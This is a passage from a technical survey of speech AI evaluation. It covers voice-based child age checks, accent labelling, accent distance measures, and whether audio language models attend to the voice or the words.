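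These figures are probably too favourable to voice checks, because a system trained mostly on adults will tend to overestimate a 16-year-old's age.

### Audio language models and children's voices

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (November 2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues tested audio language models on recordings of children from two corpora of American English. One has 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to a voice assistant. The other has classroom recordings, from which they selected 250 children aged about 8 to 11. For each clip, they asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times.

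Every "yes" to the first two questions was wrong. The table shows the percentage of usable answers in which the models classified a child as over 13.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | GPT-4o Audio Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | 23.8% | |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | 39.5% | |
| Ages 5–10, scripted, nine noise conditions | 6.1% | 17.4% | |
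| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 29.7% | 42.5% |

Child safety laws set no acceptable error rate, so Stewart and colleagues chose 5% as the limit. Only three of the twelve results meet that limit. But sound helped. When Gemini received only a transcript of the 30-second clips, it judged the children to be over 13 in 52% of its answers.

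Gemini's age estimates for the scripted clips had a correlation of 0.54 with the children's real ages, so the model had some ability to tell older from younger children. But its mean absolute error was 1.5 years, while answering "7" for every child would have given an error of 1.1 years. Stewart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged children's ages from single syllables with an error of about 1.8 years. Those children were aged 5 to 18, a much wider range, so the people may well have been better than the model.

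### Errors outside the model

In the first round of tests, Gemini's estimates for the younger children averaged 36.8 years, while their real average age was 7.4. The model described the voices as mature and resonant, and gave confident estimates for 70 of 84 scripted clips. The errors occurred because a software library converted each recording into text characters twice before sending it, which made the data exactly a third longer than a single conversion would and left the model with an unreadable string. With the library corrected, the estimate for one 7-year-old went from 48 to 7.

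Stewart and colleagues spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise and sample rate, but every experiment used the same faulty library. They would have found the problem at once if they had decoded the transmitted data and checked that it was playable audio. Testing the model on a few clips of silence would be another easy check, because a model that gives confident ages for silence isn't basing them on a voice.

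Then OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview during the study and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused to answer both yes-or-no questions in all 924 attempts at each. When prompted for an age, it sometimes replied with an offer to help and a request for the clip, which the researchers had already sent. They can't rule out that the audio never reached the model. Either way, a company that had tested its age check on the old model could no longer rely on that test.

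The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model classified a speaker as not over 13 but over 18. When asked whether the younger children were over 13, Nemotron answered yes for 39.5% of the spontaneous clips, but its age estimates were over 13 for only 8.9% of them. Nemotron's settings allowed some randomness, which can explain small differences but hardly a gap of 30 percentage points, so the wording of the question evidently affected the answer.

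### Refusals and retries

The error rates above leave out missing answers, but a real service has to treat every user as either a child or an adult. For the six-second classroom clips, GPT-4o Audio Preview gave 259 usable answers in 750 attempts, and 110 of those answers wrongly placed the child over 13.

| Treatment of the 491 missing answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 / 259 | 42.5% |
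| Treat the speaker as a child | 110 / 750 | 14.7% |
| Treat the speaker as an adult | (110 + 491) / 750 | 80.1% |

The same answers produce three very different scores, depending on the rule for counting missing answers. Because gpt-audio never answered, its error rate is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure measures its ability to judge age. Of the 491 missing answers, 284 were technical errors, 166 were refusals and 41 were unclear. These reasons matter because a technical error may disappear on the next attempt, while a refusal may be the developer's policy. A published error rate should therefore come with the number of missing answers of each kind and the rule for counting them.

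All the speakers in this study were children, so treating every unanswered case as a child looks safest. A model that classified every speaker as a child would get a perfect score. Adults and teenagers would need to take the same test to show how many people the check wrongly blocks and how it performs near the age limit.

Retries raise the chance that a child will pass as over 13. In the noise experiment, 6.1% of Gemini's answers wrongly placed a child over 13, but the researchers asked about each child 27 times, and 67.9% of the children passed at least once. If the errors had been independent, 1 − 0.939<sup>27</sup>, or about 82%, would have passed, so the errors were somewhat concentrated on particular children. Because a child needs to pass only once, a service that allows unlimited attempts should measure the share of children who ever pass.

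Taking the majority of the model's answers about each child would have stopped every child in Gemini's noise experiment. This works less well when a model repeats the same mistake. On the six-second classroom clips, a majority vote would still have put between 12% and 38% of children over 13, depending on the model.

Stewart and colleagues also tried letting a speaker pass only if the model answered "yes" to the over-13 question and estimated an age of at least 13. This brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve cases. The worst case was Nemotron on the six-second classroom clips, where a child still passed in 13.8% of paired answers and 23.6% of the children passed at least once. The rule would also block some teenagers and adults, but the researchers could not measure how many.

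### Purpose-built estimators and the ages they learned from

The models in this study are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Stewart and colleagues did not test any software built specifically to estimate age, so their results don't show whether any method could judge a child's age from six seconds of speech. The company Helix is already testing age estimates that run on the user's own phone, according to EconoTimes' *Helix Tests On-Device Voice Checks for Human Verification*.

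A system built to estimate age can still fail on children if its training data contain none. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, Chou, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available age models on 11 children aged about 7 to 9 and three adults. One model, whose youngest training group was teenagers, overestimated ages by 17 to 23 years on average, depending on how the researchers cleaned up the sound. The other model's training data included children, but the two models also differ in design, so the lack of children in the first model's training data may not be the only cause of its errors. The recordings were made inside a noisy MRI scanner, so they are a poor guide to errors on ordinary calls.

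Some audio language models may learn a similar limit. *LLaSO* (2025), a framework for building such models, includes instructions that ask for an exact age but allow only answers between 18 and 80. A model that follows those instructions can't give a correct answer for a child.

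## What does an accent label name?

No official record can confirm a speaker's accent the way a birth certificate confirms their age. Suppose one of the company's callers was born in Delhi to a Punjabi-speaking family and grew up in Glasgow. A corpus builder could label her accent in at least five ways.

| Basis of the label | Her label | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Indian, British or both | Her passport |
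| First language | Punjabi | What her family spoke at home |
| Place of upbringing | Glasgow | Where she went to school |
| Self-description | Perhaps "Scottish", perhaps "a bit of both" | How she sees herself |
| Listeners' judgement | Perhaps Scottish to an American, Scottish Asian to a Glaswegian | How she comes across |

All five labels can be accurate and still disagree. Feng and colleagues reject nationality as a label because nobody can reliably infer it from speech, particularly in multilingual or migrant communities. First language is more informative for people who learned English late, since they often carry its sounds and rhythms into English. But if the caller moved to Glasgow at two, her English may contain little trace of Punjabi. Where she grew up probably predicts her pronunciation better, although it also matters whether she spoke mostly with schoolfriends or with relatives.

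### Accent, dialect and strength

*Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements* (McGhee, Gales and Knill, 2026) defines an accent as the elements of pronunciation that let a listener identify the region or social class a speaker might come from. A dialect also includes words and grammar. If a caller says that a price is "outwith my budget", using a Scottish word for "outside", a transcript shows this dialect word but not how she pronounces the "r" in "card", which is part of her accent.

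The strength of an accent is its distance from some reference pronunciation, so a strength score means little unless the reference is known. In *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) call "accented English" a confusing term because every speaker has an accent.

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the speech recogniser Whisper as its reference and treats Whisper's average uncertainty about the words as a measure of accent strength. It uses software that identifies the language being spoken to compare three corpora of English speech.

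| Speech | Whisper's uncertainty | Clips identified as English |
|---|---|---|
| ALLSSTAR, varied first languages | 1.03 | 93% |
| L2-ARCTIC, six first languages | 1.51 | 57% |
| Svarah, speakers from India | 1.80 | 14% |

For native English, the uncertainty was 0.90. Most of the errors were the speaker's first language or a language related to or in contact with it, such as Catalan for a Spanish speaker. But Whisper can also be uncertain because of noise or unfamiliar names, and it would probably be less certain about a Glaswegian than a Californian, although both are native speakers. The score measures how far speech is from what Whisper recognises easily, which may not match how strong an accent sounds to people in Glasgow.

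### How corpora label accent

According to *Analysis of French Phonetic Idiosyncrasies for Accent Recognition* (2021), the Speech Accent Archive has 2,140 people from 177 countries reading the same English paragraph, so neither a listener nor a system can guess the accent from the text. The speakers have 214 native languages, an average of only ten speakers per language.

Common Voice relies on speakers to describe their own accents. Contributors read sentences aloud and can fill in an optional accent field (*Common Voice*, 2019). Researchers then have to turn the entries into categories. Under one rule described in *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), a speaker counts as Indian if the entry contains "india" but neither "united states" nor "england english". If the caller had entered both Indian and Scottish English, this rule would label her Indian. The categories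 also differ greatly in size. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), the training data had 4,135 American speakers and 1,026 Indian ones. Some of the 14 accents had only a few hours of speech, so the researchers merged the 14 into eight.

VCTK, a corpus of read speech that researchers often use for speech synthesis, also has self-reported accents and some information about each speaker's region. McGhee and colleagues compared several methods of telling its English, Scottish and Irish speakers apart, and every method failed on the same person. They suspect the label is wrong. The speaker may instead, like the caller from Glasgow, have a background that one national label describes badly.

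EdAcc, Sanabria and colleagues' corpus, keeps more of this background. It uses conversation because reading aloud can mask an accent, and contains almost 40 hours of video calls between people who know each other. Participants listed the languages they learned before the age of five, when they started learning English, which languages they use with family, friends and colleagues, and everywhere they had lived for more than three years. They also described their own accent. A linguist simplified these descriptions for the analysis, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example. When people had described their accent only as "fluent", the linguist chose a label based on their history. Sanabria and colleagues stress that these labels are not definitive, and consider it impossible to assign each speaker one clearly defined accent.

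The full questionnaire is more useful than any single label because a researcher could group the caller with other people raised in Scotland for one analysis and with other Punjabi speakers for another.

### Sixteen labels from eleven datasets

Feng and colleagues created a single scheme of 16 accent categories for Vox-Profile because its 11 datasets used different labelling conventions. One covers North America, and five cover England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and Ireland. Four group speakers by the family of their first language: Germanic, Romance, Slavic or Semitic. The rest are East Asia, South Asia, Southeast Asia, Oceania, South Africa and "Other".

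The scheme mixes places with language families. Feng and colleagues defend the families because related first languages often affect English in similar ways, whatever the national borders. But the caller could be placed under South Asia or Scotland, depending on which question she was asked when her corpus was collected. Clips labelled only "British" had to be excluded because that label does not identify a region.

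"Other" contains accents that were too rare in the data for a category of their own. It includes the accents of people whose first language is Uralic, such as Finnish, and of people from African countries other than South Africa. Feng and colleagues put a whole corpus of Nigerian English in this category. A system that answers "Other" for a Nigerian and a Finn is correct both times, although the two may sound nothing alike. This matters because one intended use of the benchmark is to check whether speech recognition works equally well for different accents. Sanabria and colleagues found that recognisers did worse on Nigerian English, and an average over "Other" could hide that.

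The best system, built on Whisper, was 92.8% accurate on three broad groups (North America, the British Isles and everywhere else) and 75.8% accurate on the 16 narrow ones, with macro-F1 scores of 0.889 and 0.724 respectively. On VCTK, which was not among the 11 datasets, a Vox-Profile model was 72.6% accurate but had a macro-F1 of only 0.423, so it must have done badly on some of the less common accents.

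### AccentCL's five regions

*AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) argues for fewer accent categories, for two reasons. First, accent labels usually follow political borders, but Southern and Northeastern American accents often differ more from each other than American and Canadian accents do. Second, narrow labels leave some categories with little training data and unreliable boundaries. The paper therefore merges 16 labels into five: North American, British Isles, Australasian, South Asian and Southeast Asian.

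Merging accent labels removes the doubtful border between American and Canadian speech, but it leaves the American South and Northeast under one label and puts Glasgow in the same category as London. Such broad labels may be acceptable for roughly describing a company's callers, but not for finding out whether its software fails Glaswegians.

The table compares AccentCL with two earlier classifiers, CommonAccent and Voxlect, after converting their outputs to the five regions. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100. The last column covers only clips from the Speech Accent Archive and a similar archive called IDEA, which none of the systems was trained on.

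| System | All test clips | Outside archives only |
|---|---|---|
| CommonAccent | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Voxlect | 68.1 | 82.6 |
| AccentCL | 76.9 | 83.0 |
| AccentCL without two corrections | 76.5 | 69.2 |

All the complete systems score higher on the outside archives, which suggests these recordings are easier, perhaps because archives collect clear examples of accents. AccentCL's lead over Voxlect shrinks from 8.8 points to 0.4 there, so most of its advantage is on the kinds of recording it trained on.

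The last row is the most informative. One correction compensates for common accents, and the other penalises the classifier for representing the same accent differently in different corpora. Removing both lowers the score on the outside archives by 14 points but hardly changes the overall score, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have thought the corrections useless.

### Who is listening

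Listeners often can't place an accent precisely, even one from their own country. In a 2004 experiment by the linguists Cynthia Clopper and David Pisoni, Americans assigned American speakers to six regions and were right about 30% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which people born and living in Scotland listened to a speaker from Edinburgh. Depending on the version of the test, the researchers rejected between 12% and 25% of participants, all of whom had passed the attention checks but could not identify the accent as Scottish. Some weren't sure, and others gave answers such as "Southern England".

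Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, asked 16 people living in the United States to name the accent in synthetic English speech. There were seven accents, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Intended accent | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
| American | 80% |
| British (England) | 78% |
| Hindi | 78% |
| Mandarin | 71% |
| French | 66% |
| German | 54% |
| Spanish | 54% |

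The listeners most often confused the German, French and Spanish accents with one another. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that people in the United States may be less sensitive to the differences between them. The synthesiser may also have produced these accents poorly. Playing recordings of real speakers with these accents to the same listeners would help separate the two explanations. Listeners in Europe might do better on both real and synthetic speech.

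Listeners' own accents may also affect their ratings. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 people rated from 1 to 5 whether two clips had the same accent. For real recordings, the average rating was 4.83 from listeners who shared the speaker's accent and 4.65 from other listeners. With synthetic speech included, the averages were 4.24 and 3.96. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a bias and suggest that people may be more generous towards familiar accents.

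However, both clips in each real pair came from the same person, so the best answer was usually 5, and listeners who shared the accent may simply have been more accurate. Adding pairs with different accents would show whether they were accurate or just generous, because generous listeners would rate those pairs too high. The panel also had 19 Americans but only three English people, two Canadians and one Scot, so speakers from the other six accent groups, such as Welsh and South African, had no listener who shared their accent. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences between the speakers. A fairer comparison would have American and English listeners rate the same clips.

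What listeners see can change the accent they report. In a 1992 experiment, Donald Rubin played American students a lecture recorded by a native speaker of American English. Students who saw a photograph of an Asian woman reported a stronger foreign accent than those who saw a white woman. A labeller who knows a speaker's name or sees her face might hear a stronger Delhi accent, so labellers should get only the audio.

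### Learning voices and microphones

Accent corpora often have many recordings but few speakers. L2-ARCTIC has 26,867 recordings by 24 people, four for each of six first languages. A classifier that recognised the 24 voices could label every clip correctly without learning anything about accents. The same problem affects emotion corpora, but it is worse for accent because a speaker's accent label never changes.

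He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, measured the effect. They first split the clips at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. Then they trained on three speakers of each accent and tested on the fourth, repeating this until every speaker had been tested. They also tested the classifier from the random split on other corpora.

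| Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New clips by the training speakers | 99.8% |
| Clips by new speakers | 81.4% |
| Clips from other corpora | 44.5% |

The 18-point drop for new speakers is good evidence that the classifier had relied partly on familiar voices. The 81.4% is uncertain, because each round tested only one speaker per accent, and the four rounds ranged from 79% to 87%. The further drop on other corpora has several possible causes, including different microphones, rooms and label definitions.

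He and Beigi also trained classifiers only on the other corpora. These scored 100% on test clips from those corpora but about 16% on L2-ARCTIC, roughly what guessing among six accents would give. The L2-ARCTIC score was identical in all four runs, which suggests that the classifiers gave nearly every clip the same answer. He and Beigi warn that the training data were severely imbalanced, so the classifiers may have defaulted to the most common accent. The low score therefore doesn't prove that they had learned to recognise microphones instead of accents.

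Using different speakers for training and testing shows whether a classifier depends on familiar voices, but it can't detect reliance on microphones if each accent comes from a different corpus. For example, Vox-Profile's accent data includes a separate corpus of Nigerian English, all of it labelled "Other". A classifier could learn how those recordings sound and then label new Nigerian speakers correctly because they were recorded with the same equipment. Testing it on Nigerian speakers from an unfamiliar corpus would expose this.

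The risk that a classifier recognises the recording conditions instead of the accent grows with the number of accents. *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (2024) reports that a simple classifier, trained on 53 accents from EdAcc, VCTK and recordings of the European Parliament, was right on 86% of held-out clips. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) reports only 57% accuracy on 13 accents for GenAID, an established accent classifier. The two tests used different data, so the comparison proves little, but a classifier that could recognise the parliament's microphones could rule out many of the 53 accents from that alone.

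The contrast between read sentences and conversation is just as large. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Realization in Speech Models*, trained classifiers to identify speakers' first languages. One using Whisper's encoder scored an F1 of 84 out of 100 on read sentences from L2-ARCTIC and a related corpus, but 24 on the conversations in EdAcc. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any training for the task, scored 44 and 33. EdAcc has more categories, which explains part of the drop, but the two systems also changed places. So the classifier's success on read sentences is a poor guide to which system would do better on conversations. Gemini may also have used what people said, since friends on a call sometimes mention where they come from.

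Developers can discourage a classifier from learning individual speakers' voices. Tseng and colleagues used at most 50 clips per speaker. *GE2E-AC* (2024) describes a method that trains a network to place clips with the same accent close together and clips with different accents far apart. One version also penalises the network if a second classifier can identify the speaker from the network's output. Classifiers trained with these methods still need to be tested on new speakers and new corpora.

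### Distances instead of categories

A distance measure estimates how similarly two people pronounce words, without needing to name an accent. The caller could therefore score as close to other Glaswegians and somewhat less close to Punjabi speakers from Delhi.

Listeners can judge accent similarity directly. In Zhong and colleagues' test, people heard a reference clip and two candidates, all speaking the same words, and chose the candidate with the more similar accent. The reference speaker was a woman and the candidates had a man's voice, so listeners were less likely to mistake a similar voice for a similar accent. To validate the test, the researchers used a comparison with a known answer. One candidate was a real recording of a man from Edinburgh, passed through a speech synthesiser's final stage. The other was a synthetic imitation of him with noticeable accent errors.

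In the plain version of the test, listeners showed no reliable preference for the real accent. When they also saw a transcript, had to highlight the parts that sounded different, and passed a screening, they chose the real accent 64% of the time. This version took about 31 minutes instead of 17. A simpler test could have led researchers to conclude that the imitation was as good as the real accent. But the longer method has been shown to work on only one accent and one pair of voices, and a choice between two clips doesn't show how far either is from the reference.

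Phoneticians often measure vowels instead. Each vowel has characteristic resonances, called formants. The first, *F1*, roughly reflects how high the tongue is, and the second, *F2*, how far forward it is. Software finds the middle of each vowel, measures both formants and adjusts them for the speaker's average and range. One way to combine the differences between two speakers over *V* vowels is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left[(F1_v-F1'_v)^2+(F2_v-F2'_v)^2\right]}$$

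If two speakers differ by 0.6 in *F1* and 0.8 in *F2* on every vowel, the distance between them is 1. The calculation is easy to interpret, but it ignores consonants, rhythm and melody, so it would miss most of the difference between a Scottish and an English "r".

Other measures compare whole utterances. Alignment stretches two recordings of the same sentence until matching sounds line up, then averages the remaining differences. McGhee and colleagues applied it to the positions of each speaker's tongue, lips and jaw, which software had estimated from the sound. For speakers who say different sentences, they used optimal transport, which represents each speaker's articulatory positions as a cloud of points and calculates the least total movement that would turn one cloud into the other.

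The accent distance measures were validated on VCTK by assigning each speaker to the group (England, Scotland or Ireland) that was closest on average. Each distance was also checked for correlation with a measure of how different the voices were. A low correlation is better, because two people can have the same accent and very different voices.

| Measure | Correct country | Correlation with voice difference |
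|---|---|---|
| Vowel formants | 74% | 0.28 |
| Articulation, vowels only | 91% | 0.12 |
| Articulation, aligned sentences | 99% | 0.17 |
| Articulation, optimal transport | 94% | 0.16 |
| GenAID's internal representation | 99% | 0.29 |
| Voice difference alone | 67% | |

Aligned articulation matches GenAID and depends less on the voice. It also shows where two accents differ, which GenAID's distance doesn't. When McGhee and colleagues compared a speaker from Dublin with one from Stockton-on-Tees in northern England, the difference was greatest at the "r" in words such as "airport" and "store". Only the Dubliner pronounced that "r".

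Each method has limits. Alignment needs both people to say the same sentence. Optimal transport doesn't require this, but it ignores the order of the sounds, and it worked best with several minutes of speech from each person, much more than a four-second telephone clip. The articulatory estimates leave out pitch, so they can't capture an accent's intonation.

Validating these distances is harder than the scores suggest. McGhee and colleagues tested distances by how well they recover national labels, but one reason to use distances is that those labels are crude. GenAID, which was trained on such labels, separated the three countries sharply. The articulatory distances separated Scottish and Irish speakers less clearly, in line with earlier research on vowels. A measure that separates countries less clearly may describe their accents more accurately but score worse on this test.

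For a different check, Zhong and colleagues trained a speech synthesiser for longer and longer on one American voice and assumed that its Edinburgh accent would get steadily worse. Vowel distance correlated at 0.93 with the assumed ranking of seven systems. But scores from software that compares voices, not accents, correlated perfectly with that ranking, probably because the extra training also made the systems worse at imitating the speaker. The check therefore can't show whether a measure responds to accent or to voice.

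Listeners may not separate accent from speaker identity either. In Huang and colleagues' ratings, accent similarity and speaker similarity had a correlation of 0.75 for individual clips. A better test for both listeners and software would use pairs of clips in which two speakers share an accent or one speaker imitates two accents.

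## Do audio language models use the voice or the words?

Callers sometimes mention where they come from and often mention how they feel. If a caller says "I am so happy", a program can answer "happy" from the words alone. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) uses this example to explain why a high score on an audio test may reflect skill with language rather than skill with sound.

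The simplest check is a transcript-only baseline, the score a system gets from the words without the recording. When Peng and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the transcripts for 40 questions from a published test of word stress, it got 92.5% right. The correct answers were the dictionary stress of single words, which can be known without hearing them.

A high baseline can also have a legitimate cause. The raters for IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast heard the words as well as the voice, so their labels partly record what the speaker said. It is reasonable for a model to use the words to predict those labels, but its score is then weak evidence that it would detect fury in a caller's voice when the words are polite. To test this, researchers either use speech in which the words and the voice conflict, or ask the same question with and without the original recording.

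### Speakers who misdescribe their own voices

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) describes VoxParadox, a test in which synthetic speakers make false claims about themselves. For example, an elderly-sounding voice says it is a child, or several people say that only one person is speaking. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks: age, gender, emotion, intonation, speaker identity, the number of speakers, and comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and vocal range. The options always include the answer that fits the sound and the one that fits the words.

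On average, 12 models chose the acoustically correct answer 15.3% of the time and the answer implied by the words 64.3% of the time. Most questions have four options and those on gender have two, so random guessing would score about 27%, higher than the models' average.

Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards to some of the models. This makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and much of the voice quality.

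| Model | Fits the sound | Fits the words | Fits the sound, clip reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9% | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4% | 68.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9% | 70.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6% | 81.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o Audio improved by 35 points when it could no longer recognise the words, so it must have had some unused ability to analyse the voice. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99% on gender, which accounts for its lead and makes it look like an exception. It averaged 23% on the other nine tasks, slightly below guessing.

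### Neutral words, matching words and no words

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a test built from existing recordings. In one part, actors speak neutral sentences with different emotions. In another, the words and the voice express the same emotion. A third part uses sarcastic lines from television, and a fourth uses laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The researchers ran the test on six models, one of which accepts only text.

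The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. The fifth column shows its average score if its answers to the recordings were randomly shuffled among the clips, and the last column shows the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Words | Transcript | Recording | Both | Recording, answers shuffled | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
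| Matching the voice | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 16.9% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting with the voice | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| None | | 15.7% | | 9.3% | 32.6% |

The 96.6% was easy to reach, because the correct answer for every neutral transcript is "neutral". The second row is more informative because it shows that when the words and the voice agreed, Gemini did about as well from the transcript as from the recording, and little better with both.

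Chen and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on the words than on the voice. The first row only partly supports this, because 34.9% is well above both forms of guessing. Some of those clips come from CREMA-D, where people who heard only the sound named the intended emotion 41% of the time, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose accuracy on the neutral sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the transcript as well as the recording, even though the recording already contained the same words.

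The third row is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues scored answers to the transcripts against the emotion of the words, and answers to the recordings against the emotion of the delivery, so the first two figures measure different things. Always choosing the most common label would also score higher than the second figure.

### A false description in writing

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six models real recordings with written text that misdescribed them. For example, a woman's voice came with a transcript that described the speaker as a man. The models followed the text 78% of the time on average, or 86% if sarcasm is left out. Both averages exclude the model SALMONN, whose answers the researchers had collected under an earlier scoring method. On sarcasm, three of the six models followed the text at most about a third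 of the time.

A model may follow the text because it cannot recognise emotion from the recording. From recordings alone, Phi-4-multimodal identified 13.5% of the acted emotions, about what guessing among eight would give. It followed a false text 93% of the time. Audex, a larger model, identified 61% of the emotions from recordings alone, yet it followed a false text 99% of the time. Audex's result is more worrying because it could often identify the emotion without the text.

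### The right answer for a synthetic voice

A synthetic voice has only the age and emotion that listeners perceive in it. Pang and colleagues nevertheless took most of VoxParadox's labels from how they made the clips. For age and gender, they relied on the company ElevenLabs's descriptions of its voices. For pitch, speed, volume and vocal range, they altered the sound by known amounts. Because a synthesiser may not produce the intended emotion, they kept an emotion clip only if a separate emotion classifier labelled the reversed audio with that emotion.

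They then asked people to judge 200 of the 2,000 items, 20 per task. The table compares the human scores with the average score of the 12 models, calculated here from the published results.

| Task | Individual people | Majority of people | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Speed comparison | 92% | 100% | 13% |
| Pitch comparison | 88% | 100% | 12% |
| Age | 61% | 75% | 11% |
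| Emotion | 61% | 60% | 11% |
| Intonation | 56% | 80% | 12% |

The labels for gender, speed and pitch are reliable, and the models clearly fail on them. The labels for age and emotion are much less reliable. Pang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to natural variation in how people judge subjective categories. But a synthetic voice has no real age for listeners to get wrong. Their judgements are the only evidence for the label, so a label that two in five of them reject is doubtful.

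The emotion classifier used to filter VoxParadox's clips is a poor substitute for listeners. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on human recordings did badly on synthetic speech, even after four annotators had removed the clips that failed to convey the intended emotion. The filter may therefore have discarded convincing clips and kept unconvincing ones. It may also favour models that resemble the classifier. Kimi-Audio scored 79% on the emotion task, well above the individual human scores.

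Listeners can check synthetic clips. For *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), which is mainly about whether voice assistants act on what they hear, five people judged an emotional and a neutral version of each scenario from the audio alone, in random order and without seeing the intended labels. If they had heard distress in both versions, the researchers would have known that the words were responsible.

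### When believing the speaker is reasonable

Pang and colleagues also gave people and models different instructions in VoxParadox, which weakens the comparison between them. They told the people to judge the vocal delivery, but asked the models questions such as "How does the speaker feel in the recording?" A speaker who claims to be happy is giving direct testimony about their feelings, so "happy" is a defensible answer to that question.

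Contradictions like these are also rare in ordinary speech. Suppose 1,000 callers state their age group and 990 tell the truth, while a model that judges age group from the voice alone is right 60% of the time. The model will contradict 396 of the true statements and correct about six of the ten false ones. If it trusted the voice in every conflict, it would be right in less than 2% of them. Trusting the words is therefore sensible in ordinary speech, but it gives the wrong answer every time in VoxParadox, where every statement is false. Pang and colleagues call VoxParadox a stress test and recommend reporting its scores alongside scores on natural speech.

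This defence doesn't cover every task, since a speaker has no special authority on which of three clips has the highest pitch. Some speakers also have a reason to mislead, such as a child trying to pass an age check or a distressed caller who says she is fine. In research cited by *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), tone often outweighed meaning when listeners judged emotion. By contrast, *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), which compares models with human listeners and an acoustic classifier, found that the models relied mostly on the words.

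There is also evidence that the reliability of text doesn't fully explain why models follow it. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested conflicts about content, in which a speaker might say "three cats" while an accompanying transcript has "five cats". Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, despite instructions to follow the audio. When Billa replaced the audio with an accurate transcript and kept the same warnings, the rate fell to 1.6%, which shows that the model gave a statement less weight as audio than as text.

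Instructions can change this. On the English and Japanese clips, telling Gemini that the transcript was deliberately corrupted reduced the rate from 19.0% to 3.8%, while asking it to transcribe the audio first raised the rate to 33%. VoxEmo's scores also depended heavily on the wording of the request, so a developer should try several wordings before concluding that a model can't use the voice.

### The same question with and without the recording

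Tests that use ordinary recordings avoid the problem of speakers whose voice contradicts their words. *GlobeAudio* (2026) replaced the recordings in a multilingual test with transcripts, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy fell by 8.7 points on average. *GlobeAudio* attributes the drop to the loss of prosody and other vocal cues. But Billa's results show that a model may also treat text and sound differently when the content is the same.

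In a more careful comparison, Peng and colleagues tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13,707 questions from 92 tasks in six existing benchmarks. For 36 of the tasks, the words are usually enough. Another 30 concern a property of the whole recording, such as the speaker's age or emotion or the number of speakers. Twelve concern a pattern within the recording, such as which word is stressed. The other 14 mix these demands, and Peng and colleagues left them out of the averages.

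They asked each question with five different inputs.

| Accuracy | What the model receives besides the question and options |
|---|---|
| *N* | Nothing |
| *A* | A transcript made by Whisper |
| *T* | A synthetic reading of that transcript |
| *O* | The original recording |
| *AO* | The transcript and the original recording |

Two differences between these scores, called recording gains, estimate what the original recording contributes beyond its words:

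$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

If a model scores 60% with the synthetic reading and 70% with the original, *S* is 10 points. If it scores 62% with the transcript and 71% with both, *H* is 9 points. *T* is the average score on two synthetic readings of each transcript, one in a woman's voice and one in a man's, so a model that always reported the gender of the synthetic voice would be right half the time.

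The gain *S* compares sound with sound, but synthetic speech may cause model errors that natural speech does not. The gain *H* avoids synthetic speech, but it depends on how well the model combines text with audio. A pattern that appears in both gains is unlikely to come from either flaw alone, although an error in the Whisper transcript could affect both.

Both gains were close to zero on the tasks that can be done from the words alone, as they should be. The table shows the other two groups, with *T* calculated from the published *O* and *S*.

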